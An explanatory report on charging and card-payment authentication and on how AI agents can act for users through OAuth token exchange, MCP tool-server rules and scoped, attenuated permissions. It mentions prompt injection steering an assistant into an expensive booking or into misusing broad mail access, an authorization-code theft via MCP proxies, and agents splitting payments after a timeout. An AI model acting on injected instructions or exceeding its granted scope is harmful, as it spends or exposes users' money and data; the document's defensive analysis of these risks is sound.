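The design also exposes drivers to tracking. Kailus and colleagues object that the station operator sees the customer's account identifier at every charge, and that the provider learns the exact time and place. Regular charging at a hospital, for example, could reveal something about a driver's health. They propose credentials that let a car prove it has a valid contract without giving the station a traceable identifier, and their prototype added little overhead. The industry would still need to agree on another format.

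Simpler systems compete with Plug and Charge. One, called Autocharge, gives drivers the same experience on older chargers, but attackers can easily impersonate a customer's car and charge at that customer's expense. Löw and colleagues suggest having the car send the station's identifier to its carmaker, whose system would then start the session remotely, as charging apps already do. This would remove the need for contract certificates and for a certificate system shared across manufacturers. The car would need an internet connection, and the carmaker would control access to payment, although carmakers already control which contracts a car can install.

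## How card networks authenticate cards and authorize payments

A charging station checks the car's contract certificate and then usually asks the customer's provider to approve the charge. Card payments also separate authentication from authorization. Most chip cards follow EMV, a standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa that covers inserted cards, contactless cards and phone payments. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of EMV cards at 12.8 billion.

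### The parties and the rulebook

Suppose a guest pays €60 by card for dinner at a hotel restaurant. Five parties take part:

- the cardholder, here the guest;
- the issuer, the bank that gave the guest the card and runs the account behind it;
- the merchant, here the hotel;
- the acquirer, the bank that processes card payments for the hotel;
- the card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, whose network connects the acquirer with the issuer.

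The acquirer may also supply the hotel's payment terminal, according to the EMV Migration Forum's *Standardization of Terminology* (2013).

The guest has a contract with the issuer, and the hotel has one with the acquirer, but the two banks may have no contract with each other. Instead, each has agreed to the scheme's rulebook as a condition of joining. The rulebook sets out when an issuer must pay, how the banks settle and how they handle disputes, so the hotel can accept a card from a bank it has never dealt with. A scheme also reduces the number of contracts needed to connect 1,000 issuers with 1,000 acquirers from a million (one for each pair) to 2,000 (one for each bank).

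EMV specifies the messages that the card, the terminal and the issuer exchange. It does not cover the transfer of money between accounts, as Hofmeier and colleagues point out, so the hotel depends on the card network's rulebook to get paid.

### Two proofs from one chip

Older cards stored fixed data on a magnetic stripe, so anyone who copied the stripe could make a working card. A chip computes fresh data for each payment. It can produce two proofs, a signature for the merchant and a cryptogram for the bank that issued the card.

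The chip creates the signature with its private key. Thescheme's root authority signs the issuer's certificate, and the issuer signs the card's certificate, which contains the matching public key. The terminal stores the root keys of the schemes it accepts, so it can check both certificates without a network connection, much as the hotel checks the booking assistant's certificate.

The cryptogram is a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC exposes any change to a message, as a signature does, but the same secret key both produces and checks the MAC. The card and the issuer share a master key from the day the issuer makes the card. The terminal doesn't have this key, so it can't check the cryptogram and only passes it along. For each payment, the card adds one to a counter and derives a new session key from the master key and the counter.

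In a toy version, the master key is 29, and each calculation multiplies two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. On the card's 12th payment, 29 × 12 = 348, which gives a session key of 57. For €60, 57 × 60 = 3,420, which gives a cryptogram of 25. If somebody changes the amount to €600, the issuer calculates 56 instead of 25 and refuses the payment. On the 13th payment, the session key is 86 and the cryptogram for €60 is 19, so the old cryptogram fails with the new counter value. The issuer can also refuse a counter value it has already seen. Anyone could work backward to the key in this toy version, but the cipher in real cards prevents that.

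The issuer largely determines what the cryptogram covers. The card stores lists of the data that the terminal must supply, according to *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) from EMVCo, the consortium of card schemes that maintains the standard. The recommended minimum includes the card number, the counter and the type of cryptogram, according to *Unlinkability of an Improved Key Agreement Protocol for EMV 2nd Gen Payments* (2021). If the terminal doesn't recognize an item on a list, it sends zeros. An old terminal can therefore accept a new card, but the cryptogram then covers zeros instead of the data the issuer wanted.

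### One purchase, step by step

Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020), in *The EMV Standard*, pieced together the sequence of messages from more than 2,000 pages of specifications and logs of over 30 real transactions. For an inserted card that uses both proofs, the dinner payment runs as follows:

1. The terminal and the card agree on a payment application, such as Visa Credit. If the card requests them, the terminal sends details such as the amount, currency, country and date, along with a random number.
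2. The terminal reads the card number, the expiry date, the two certificates and an index that identifies the root key. It looks up that key, then checks the issuer's certificate and the card's.
3. The guest enters a PIN, and the terminal encrypts it for the issuer.
4. The terminal can decline the payment, approve it offline or send it to the issuer. Here the amount exceeds the terminal's offline limit, so it asks the card for a cryptogram that requests online approval.
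5. The card computes the cryptogram over the transaction details, the counter and a record of the card's own capabilities. It then signs the cryptogram, the cryptogram's type, a hash of the transaction details and two random numbers, one from the terminal and one of its own.
6. The terminal checks the signature. It sends the transaction details, the cryptogram and the encrypted PIN through the acquirer and the scheme's network to the issuer.
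7. The issuer recomputes the cryptogram, checks the PIN and the account, and runs its own fraud detection. It sends back a code for approval or refusal, with a second MAC that ties this code to the cryptogram it received.
8. The terminal passes the reply to the card, which produces a final cryptogram to record the outcome.

Neither proof identifies the person holding the card, so the issuer needs the PIN as well. A phone can check a fingerprint or face instead, and small contactless payments can go through without any of these checks.

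In step 5, the card can return a more cautious response than the terminal requested. If the terminal requests offline approval, the card can require online approval or decline the payment, depending on how the issuer has configured it. But if the terminal requests online approval, the card can't approve the payment offline.

### Static, dynamic and combined data authentication

The signature in step 5 is an example of combined data authentication, the strongest of three methods that Basin and colleagues describe. The older two leave the terminal vulnerable to different kinds of fraud.

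| Method | Who signs what | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (SDA) | The issuer signs the card's fixed data once | Changing the card number or expiry date | Copying the data and signature to another chip |
| Dynamic (DDA) | The card signs fresh random numbers at each payment | Changing the fixed data, and copying the card | Changing the card's later approval or refusal |
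| Combined (CDA) | The card also signs the transaction details and its cryptogram | All of the above | Misuse of the genuine card, for instance after a theft |

With static authentication, a criminal can copy the data from a genuine card onto a blank chip. The issuer's signature still verifies because the signed data is the same. The copy lacks the master key, so the issuer would reject its cryptogram online, but a terminal that approves payments offline would accept the copy.

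Dynamic authentication stops this, because the copy also lacks the card's private key and can't sign the terminal's random number. But the signature doesn't cover the payment itself. *EMV Key Management*, a white paper from the security company Cryptomathic, describes how an attacker could let a genuine card pass this check and then alter the message that contains the card's decision. The terminal can't check the cryptogram, so it may mistake a refusal for an approval. Combined authentication avoids this problem by including the card's decision in the signed data. Plug and Charge has a weakness similar to that of dynamic authentication, because the car signs random bytes but nothing about the station.

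Basin and colleagues tested these differences with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that violates a given property. One property was that an issuer never has to decline a payment for a bad cryptogram after the terminal has accepted it. Among the 19 workable configurations for inserted cards, all 12 with static or dynamic authentication failed, and all seven with combined authentication passed. Four of those seven still failed a different property, because an attacker could make the card and the terminal disagree about whether the PIN had been checked.

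Many payments don't use both proofs. Visa's contactless version usually relies on either the signature or online approval, not both. Its signature is a variant of dynamic authentication that also covers some transaction data. All three methods give the terminal a unique card identifier, which merchants could use to track a customer, much as station operators could track a driver by their charging contract.

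### Offline authentication and live authorization

The certificate chain is evidence that a member bank issued the card. It stays valid even if the cardholder has reached the credit limit, closed the account or reported the card stolen an hour ago. If certificates had to reflect these changes, the issuer would have to replace them constantly. Card networks instead ask the issuer for approval at the time of payment, because the issuer knows the state of the account and has agreed under the rulebook to pay for what it approves.

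The issuer's decision also involves commercial judgment. Hofmeier and colleagues note that accepting some bad payments can make sense, because wrongly refusing good ones drives customers away and may cost more than the fraud.

Issuers approve most payments online, but where the connection is poor, a terminal can accept a payment offline and send the cryptogram later. If the cryptogram turns out to be wrong, the customer may already have left with the goods, and the merchant risks not being paid. Authenticating a card offline does not commit the merchant to accepting the payment, because the terminal can check the signature and still wait for the issuer's approval.

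Online approval requires a working connection and gives the issuer a record of where and when each customer pays, but it also gives the issuer direct evidence that its card took part. A dishonest merchant can't forge a cryptogram because it doesn't have the key. A charging provider receives only the customer's account identifier from the station operator, so it has to trust the operator's claim that the car signed anything.

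A live decision like this would help answer two of the hotel's questions about the booking assistant: whether its permission still stands and whether somebody will pay. The issuer would see the amount and the merchant, but not the user's original request. If the assistant booked a €450 suite and the account had enough credit, the issuer could approve the payment without knowing about the €300 limit.

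### Payment tokens

The chip's proofs protect a payment only if the chip takes part. Online, customers have traditionally typed in their card number, which gives every shop the data needed to charge the card again. Payment tokenization replaces that number with a payment token, which travels through the card networks in its place. Unlike an OAuth token, which grants access to a service, a payment token stands in for a card number, and it may stay in use for as long as the customer keeps a card on file. EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation* (2024) describes how a payment token's use can be limited to a particular device, merchant or purpose.

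A company that obtains such tokens is a token requestor. The Boston Fed's *Evolution of payment tokenization* gives mobile wallet providers and shopping applications as examples, and an online shop that stores its customers' cards can be one too. The requestor must register with a token service provider, which issues the tokens on behalf of card issuers. EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) sets out the steps for adding a card to a phone:

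1. The cardholder enters the card number in a payment app.
2. The app's provider sends the number to the token service provider, together with its own requestor identifier.
3. The token service provider asks the issuer to verify the cardholder.
4. If the issuer approves, the token service provider creates the token and delivers it to the app's provider, and the app stores it on the phone.

To pay at the hotel, the guest holds the phone to the terminal, which receives the token and a cryptogram. The payment then goes through the usual network to the issuer for approval, and the hotel never handles the card number.

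This token works only from that phone. If someone copied it and typed it into a website, the field that records how the terminal received the number would have the wrong value. An online shop can get a token that works only at that shop, so thieves who stole it from the shop's database couldn't use it elsewhere. For a customer without an account at the shop, a token can cover one checkout and any later charges by the shop that follow from it. An online wallet may share one token with several merchants only if they have registered with the wallet's provider.

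The token cryptogram prevents someone from reusing a copied token where these limits allow it, because each cryptogram is valid for a single transaction. It can also tie the payment to a particular phone. EMVCo's guide includes a cryptogram in phone payments at a terminal but makes it optional for online wallets. Without one, a wallet token is protected only by the restrictions on the merchant, the device and how the token reaches the merchant.

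Separate tokens also help when a phone is lost. The token service provider can delete the phone's token and issue another for the new phone, while the plastic card and the tokens at online shops keep working.

A booking assistant could similarly have its own token, restricted to one hotel. But the usual restrictions in EMVCo's guide concern the device, the merchant and the way the token reaches the merchant, so they would not stop the assistant from paying for the €450 suite instead of the €300 room. EMVCo published the current version of its tokenization framework in July 2026 and is drafting a framework for payments by agents, which may lead to further changes.

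### Card fraud before and after the chip

The United States adopted chip cards later than Europe, and the Federal Reserve measured fraud during the switch. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report these figures from a survey of card networks:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
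| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

In-person fraud fell by 21%, but remote fraud, which includes online and telephone purchases, rose by 34%. The overall fraud rate hardly changed. Growth in online shopping can't fully explain the increase, because remote fraud also rose as a share of remote spending, to $18.71 per $10,000.

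Chips most directly address counterfeit card fraud. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that losses from this fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, while Gerdes and colleagues report that every other type of card fraud increased. This is consistent with criminals moving to payments that don't use the chip, although two years of totals can't show that the same criminals switched. The figures also exclude scams in which the cardholder makes the payment, and include some money that banks or customers later recovered.

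Card fraud in Europe peaked at 0.048% of spending in 2008, according to European Central Bank (ECB) figures in Finextra's copy of a 2023 press release. By 2012, card issuers and merchants in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) had almost finished moving to chips, but the ECB's *Third report on card fraud* (2014) found that fraud rose in 2012. Remote payments accounted for 60% of the losses. In-person fraud also increased, because it shifted to countries outside SEPA where security was weaker.

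As more of those countries adopted chips, counterfeiting became much less common. The ECB found that losses from counterfeit cards fell by 37% in 2020 and by another 42% in 2021, which left this kind of fraud "almost eradicated". The pandemic also reduced travel in those years, so chips may not explain the whole decline. The ECB (2023) reported that remote payments made up about 84% of card fraud in 2021.

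The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) reported that total card fraud had fallen to its lowest rate on record, 0.028% of spending. Remote fraud had fallen by 12% in a year, after European law began to require strong customer authentication for many online payments. This requires customers to confirm a payment with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and possession of a phone.

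The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) says this requirement still works against the fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. But total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion and credit transfers for €2.5 billion, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). In more than half of the credit transfer fraud by value, criminals manipulated the payer, typically into authenticating correctly and sending them the money.

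## Acting for a user without posing as the user

When an AI assistant books a hotel room with a guest's card, the hotel's records may not show that software made the booking rather than the guest.

In impersonation, the assistant uses the guest's own login, or a token that identifies only the guest, so the hotel records the booking as made by the guest. In delegation, the assistant receives some of the guest's authority, and the request identifies both the guest and the assistant. An agent can also act under its own authority. If operator X runs an agent that collects room prices for the operator's own use, no guest is involved, so the hotel should record only the agent.

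Under the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an agent impersonates a user if the recipient can't distinguish the two within the rights that the token grants. The agent doesn't need a stolen password or unlimited access to do this. An assistant whose token is good for only one booking still impersonates the guest if the token doesn't identify the assistant.

An agent that logs in as its user can cause harm even when it has permission to act. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every record, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records, and the physician relies on an incomplete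 recommendation. If the login had identified the agent and its limitations, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

### Token exchange

Token exchange lets a client trade one token for another that suits its next request. In the hotel case, it could run as follows:

1. The assistant sends the hotel's authorization server a subject token, which represents the guest, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It also specifies the service where it wants to use the new token.
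2. The server checks both tokens. The subject token may contain a "may_act" claim that identifies who is allowed to act for the guest. (A claim is one field of a token.)
3. If the server's policy allows the request, it issues a new token for the booking system.

Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token. Even with one, the server decides whether the new token will name both parties. If it does, the token might contain this:

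```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.hotel.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "guest-4821",
  "scope": "book_room",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant-7.operator-x.example"
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on December 5, 2026. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, here the guest, and "act" identifies the actor, here the assistant. Without "act", the booking system would treat the request as the guest's own. If the assistant were acting under its own authority, "sub" would contain its identifier instead of the guest's.

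### Chains of agents

Suppose the assistant hands the booking to a payment agent, which exchanges the token again. The new token keeps the guest in "sub" and puts one "act" claim inside another:

```json
"sub": "guest-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent.operator-y.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant-7.operator-x.example"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the current request, and the most deeply nested is the one that acted first. A hotel investigating a wrong booking could trace the claims from the payment agent back to the assistant and the guest.

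However, the hotel can't use the whole chain to decide whether to accept the booking. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only" and require the recipient to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor. Even if the hotel had blocked assistant 7 for making false bookings, the standard would not allow it to refuse this token on the grounds that assistant 7 appears earlier in the chain.

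The hotel also has to trust the authorization server's history of who took part, because the standard doesn't require the assistant or the payment agent to sign its own step. *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, a blog post by WorkOS, which sells login software, describes a March 2026 discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list about attackers who insert themselves between two legitimate steps. One suggested fix would require the intended recipient of each token to be the party that makes the next exchange.

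Exchanging a token doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the guest's original token is later renewed or withdrawn, the payment agent's token doesn't automatically change with it. The standard permits a narrower scope at each step but doesn't require one. It also doesn't specify which servers should trust each other.

Further proposals would fill some of these gaps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require the recipient to validate every step in the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that existing standards don't define one consistent way to represent actors across different types of token.

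### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the permission

South and colleagues want any third party to be able to verify that an agent is an AI, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. They first circulated the idea in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* in January 2025. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for logins. An OpenID provider authenticates users and vouches for them to other sites.

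The guest logs in to the provider and gets an ID token with information about the guest. The guest then registers the assistant with the provider, or the assistant's vendor does this automatically when it creates the assistant. Registration gives the assistant an identity of its own, which can include its capabilities and known failure modes. Finally, the guest issues a delegation token that authorizes the assistant to do certain tasks. The hotel can check these credentials with the provider.

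Separate credentials would let a guest give the same assistant one permission for hotels and another for work documents without creating a second identity for it. But the hotel has to accept the OpenID provider, and the hotel learns that the assistant acts for a particular person even if it only needs to know that somebody will pay. South and colleagues argue for the design but don't measure how well it works in use.

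South and colleagues also criticize OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser. Users logged in to websites themselves, and the browser stored the logins as cookies. The agent never needed the password, but its actions on each site still appeared to be the user's. They say this setup also limited users' ability to withdraw access, control permissions and check afterward what the agent had done.

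### Reusing existing standards

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an agent is a workload, and that existing standards for workloads and delegated access can be combined to cover most of what it needs. Their July 2026 IETF draft describes the AIMS model and defines no new protocol. The six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

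The agent gets a short-lived workload credential through SPIFFE or WIMSE. To act for a guest, it uses the ordinary OAuth exchange but authenticates to the authorization server with that credential instead of a fixed secret. In the resulting token, "client_id" identifies the agent and "sub" identifies the guest. An agent acting under its own authority uses OAuth's client credentials grant, which involves no user.

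The draft also separates the language model from the software around it. Only the software may hold credentials, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. For every authorization decision, the operator must log the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action and the outcome.

Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in the "client_id" field, whereas the token exchange standard identifies it in "act". Hotel software that checks only "act" could therefore treat a request from an agent identified in "client_id" as one made directly by the guest. Checking "client_id" does not fully solve the problem, because OAuth uses that field for any client application, including a travel app that the guest operates directly.

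Before the assistant can ask for a token, something has to turn the guest's plain-language goal into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this difficult step to happen during planning, but their draft leaves it to others to work out how.

### Rules for tool servers

Many agents reach outside services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool servers, programs that offer actions such as searching for rooms or making a booking. Under the protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (July 28, 2026), a client must specify which tool server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for another server. If the tool server needs to call a further service, it must get a separate token for that service and must never pass on the one it received from the client.

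Under these rules, a dishonest or compromised room-search tool can't take the token it gets from the assistant and use it at the payment service. But the rules mainly govern where a token works. Whoever runs the authorization server decides its details, so a token can satisfy every rule and still identify only the guest.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. A remote server that supports it should follow these rules, but a server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from the computer's environment. These credentials are often fixed keys.

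### The confused deputy

A tool server that uses its own credentials to carry out other people's requests can become a confused deputy. The problem arises when four things are true:

1. A program, the deputy, has more authority than some of the parties that send it requests.
2. One of those parties asks for something that it has no right to do itself.
3. The deputy carries out the request with its own credential, which doesn't identify who asked.
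4. The service that receives the request checks only whether the deputy has permission.

The service then allows an action that it would have refused if the party had asked directly. Suppose a hotel's tool server has a credential that lets it change any reservation. Guest A's assistant asks it to cancel guest B's room. The reservation database accepts the tool server's credential and cancels the room, although guest A has no right to cancel it.

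Naming both parties removes the third condition. The tool server now presents a token with guest A as the subject and itself as the actor. The database must also check whether guest A may cancel that reservation, and it should require both guest A and the tool server to have permission. If either one's permission were enough, the tool server's broad access would still let the request through. The token must also come from an authorization server that has authenticated guest A. If the tool server could fill in the guest's name itself, an attacker might get it to write "guest B".

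A token that identifies both the guest and the assistant doesn't prevent misuse of rights the guest does have. If the guest is allowed to book the most expensive suite and a prompt injection leads the assistant to book it, the token still correctly identifies them both but contains no trace of the attacker. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, information can influence an agent's decision without having any authority to approve the result, and a token records only the authority.

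A server can also attach the wrong guest to a request. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues which found that tool servers commonly store an authorization and reuse it for later requests, whoever sends them. Guest B's request could therefore go out with guest A's token. Both names in the token would be genuine, but the guest it names would not be the one who made the request.

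*Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the MCP rules, covers another variant. Some tool servers act as proxies and use a single client identifier at an outside service for every program that connects to them. An attacker can register a program with the proxy and send the user a link. If the outside service has a record of the user approving the proxy, it may issue an authorization code without a new consent prompt, and the attacker can end up with the code. The outside service can identify the user and the proxy but not the attacker's program, so the proxy must get the user's consent for each newly registered program before it contacts the service.

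### New protocols or existing ones

Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth rests on assumptions about human users that agents violate by design. In their view, an organization that applies OAuth to agents without changing it ends up either replaying the user's token or handing out broad fixed keys, and both make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes a new kind of credential, a signed "Delegation Grant" that is separate from the credentials that establish identity. It would record who gave authority to whom and within what limits. A verifier would check the whole chain of grants, even if the parties used different identity systems. The proposal is a conceptual architecture, so there is no evidence yet of how it would perform between companies.

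Kasselman and colleagues reply that many new designs duplicate existing mechanisms, often because their developers don't know about them, and that the new designs may not work together. An operator would then have to support several systems, each with its own weaknesses.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds OAuth 2.1 adequate when the agent and the service belong to the same trust domain and the user is present, as when a company's assistant searches the company's own files. It finds OAuth less suitable for agents that cross between organizations, keep working after the user has left, or start other agents. It also reports that no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions in one shared chat. An assistant that books a hotel room by clicking through the hotel's website bypasses the controls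 that protect the hotel's programming interface.

The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. South and colleagues and the OIDC-A proposal both extend OpenID Connect instead of replacing it, and Kasselman and colleagues hope their draft will help identify gaps that need new work. A hotel that runs its own authorization server can name both the guest and the assistant with today's standards. A chain of agents from several companies needs at least an extension that makes the earlier steps verifiable. But neither an extension nor a new format would give the hotel a reason to trust a server run by a company it has never dealt with.

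### What tool servers use in practice

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet devices and services to look for MCP tool servers. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and identified 7,973 live servers from the replies. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not a tool server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
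|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The search engines don't cover private networks, so the figures describe only publicly reachable servers.

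In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found even less use of OAuth. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of those, 91.8% had no OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The two samples came from different sources, and the population changes quickly. Three days after one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers in it had disappeared. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so fewer than 91.8% may have been open to everyone.

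Open-source tool servers also use fixed keys more often than OAuth. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which were valid.

Because a fixed key doesn't show who sent a request, scans of servers can't measure how many agents share accounts or impersonate their users.

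Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, an anonymous client could register any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send the user a genuine login link, and the server would then send the authorization code to the attacker. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers chose servers that let clients register automatically and had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls. Eighty-one of the 119 also used OAuth to reach another service for the user, which puts them in the deputy's position.

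Hosting platforms may have more influence than individual developers on whether MCP servers require authentication. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted on Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. That 35% was only seven servers, but Smithery's design explains the difference. It puts its own OAuth server in front of every MCP server it hosts, so developers get authentication without having to set it up.

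## Setting limits on what an agent may do

A token that names both the guest and the assistant still has to specify what the assistant may do. For a hotel booking, the scope could set a limit on each of seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Limit for the booking |
|---|---|
| Action | Search and book, but not cancel |
| Resource | Standard rooms, on this guest's account |
| Amount | At most €300 |
| Recipient | Payment to this hotel only |
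| Time | Until 6 p.m. today |
| Number of uses | One booking |
| Further delegation | One sub-agent, which may not delegate again |

Many permissions in use today specify only the action and, roughly, the resource. Suppose the assistant needs to find one message from the hotel in the guest's mailbox and answer it. With a permission to "read and write mail", it can read every message and write to anyone, any number of times, until the token expires. An attacker could use all of that access through a prompt injection.

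A limit set by the user can also be missing from the credential the agent receives. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential grants a general right to send mail. The mail service can therefore correctly validate the credential and still deliver the summary to Bob.

Some services offer finer scopes. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, an app's token can expire after one hour and cover only named repositories, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Even an hour can be longer than an agent needs access. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs one extra file for one step, and proposes a monitor that withdraws access to it when the step ends.

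The usual goal is least privilege, the smallest scope that lets the agent finish the task. That scope depends on how the agent plans to do the task. An assistant that asks the guest for a loyalty number doesn't need access to the mailbox, but one that searches the mailbox for the number does. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that a task can have several minimal permission sets, with no standard rule for choosing among them. Rating permissions by level doesn't settle the choice. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 service addresses and one that reaches 355.

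### Passing on less than one holds

Attenuation means that an agent can pass on no more authority than it received. Let *S* be the set of individual requests that an agent's credential permits, each specified by its action, amount, recipient and other details. Any credential the agent passes on must permit a set *T* ⊆ *S*. For example, an agent with a €300 cap per booking can pass on a €200 cap, because every booking for at most €200 is also within the €300 cap.

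*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the definition of a scope to include forbidden combinations, such as reading the guest's passport scan and messaging an outsider in the same job. When two scopes are combined, the result allows only the resources, actions and types of data that both allow, and forbids every combination that either forbids.

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which no holder can remove them. A toy version can use the same arithmetic as the card cryptogram, taking remainders after division by 97. The hotel multiplies its secret key, 29, by the token's serial number, 5, to get 145, and uses the remainder, 48, as the starting tag. To add "at most €300", coded as 7, the assistant computes 48 × 7 = 336 and replaces the tag with the remainder, 45. To add "one night", coded as 11, it computes 45 × 11 = 495 and replaces the tag with the remainder,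 10. It then passes on the serial number, both restrictions and the final tag.

The hotel starts from its secret key, repeats the calculations and also gets 10. A sub-agent that deleted "one night" would need the tag 45. It never received that tag, and couldn't work it out if the tags came from a real macaroon's hash function. The hotel accepts a request only if it meets every restriction on the list, so adding a restriction can never widen the scope.

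The drawback, as Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out, is that anyone who can check a macaroon also holds the key needed to forge one. If a token had to work at fifty hotels, each could forge tokens for the other forty-nine. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses a chain of public-key signatures instead. Each agent adds a signed block that names the next agent and its limits. For the booking, such a chain could have three steps:

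| Step | Signed by | Given to | Actions | Price cap | Expires | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guest's system | Assistant | Search, book, cancel | €300 | 18:00 | 2 |
| 2 | Assistant | Booking agent | Search, book | €250 | 17:00 | 1 |
| 3 | Booking agent | Payment agent | Book | €200 | 16:30 | 0 |

The payment agent sends the whole chain with its request. The hotel verifies the three signatures and checks that each row stays within the limits of the one above: {book} ⊆ {search, book} ⊆ {search, book, cancel}, €200 ≤ €250 ≤ €300, and likewise for the times and handovers. It then checks the request against the last row. A €190 booking at 16:10 passes, but a cancellation or a €220 booking fails. If the booking agent had written €400 in step 3, the hotel would reject the chain.

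The agents can narrow the scope without contacting the guest's system, whereas in ordinary OAuth only the authorization server can do so. The hotel can also check the limits offline. In the prototype described in *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), this check took less than a millisecond. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also checks every step for revocation, but an offline verifier can't get up-to-date revocation information.

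Prakash ran 600 simulated attacks of six kinds against AIP, and it rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two worked because ordinary tokens don't limit handovers or require a statement of purpose. AIP adds both features, so the comparison favors it. Even with AIP, a thief could still replay a stolen chain until it expired.

### Why narrower permissions can still overspend

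The subset rule applies to each request separately, but a budget limits their total cost. Suppose the guest allows €300 for a room and a train ticket together. The assistant doesn't know how the cost will split, so it lets one sub-agent spend up to €200 on the room and another up to €200 on the train. Both caps are below €300, so both chains are valid. The sub-agents can then book a €190 room and a €170 ticket, which together cost €360 and exceed the guest's budget.

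*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget, and describes two remedies. One is to give each agent a fixed share, such as €150. The shares can't add up to more than €300, but neither agent can use what the other leaves, so the €190 room is out of reach. The other is a shared counter that reserves money before anyone spends it:

1. The counter starts at €300.
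2. The room agent asks for €190. The counter checks the balance and deducts the money in one indivisible step, leaving €110.
3. The train agent asks for €170. The counter refuses, and the agent looks for a ticket that costs €110 or less.
4. The hotel charges only €180, so the counter returns €10.

If checking and deducting were separate steps, both agents could see €300 before either deduction took effect.

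A lost message can lead to overspending even when the counter is correct, according to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). Suppose the room agent sends its payment and the hotel's reply never arrives. The assistant assumes that the payment failed and returns €190 to the counter. The train agent spends €170, and then the hotel's charge goes through. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is a verified receipt or proof that no payment occurred. If neither arrives, the system writes the money off. At any moment, the amounts available, in transit between agents, reserved, in doubt, spent and written off must add up to the original budget. Their design stayed within budget in simulated crashes and lost connections, but they haven't tested it in a live payment system.

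Retries cause a related problem. A payment service can recognize a repeated request by its identifier, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the payment or use another tool, and the service would then treat the retry as a new request.

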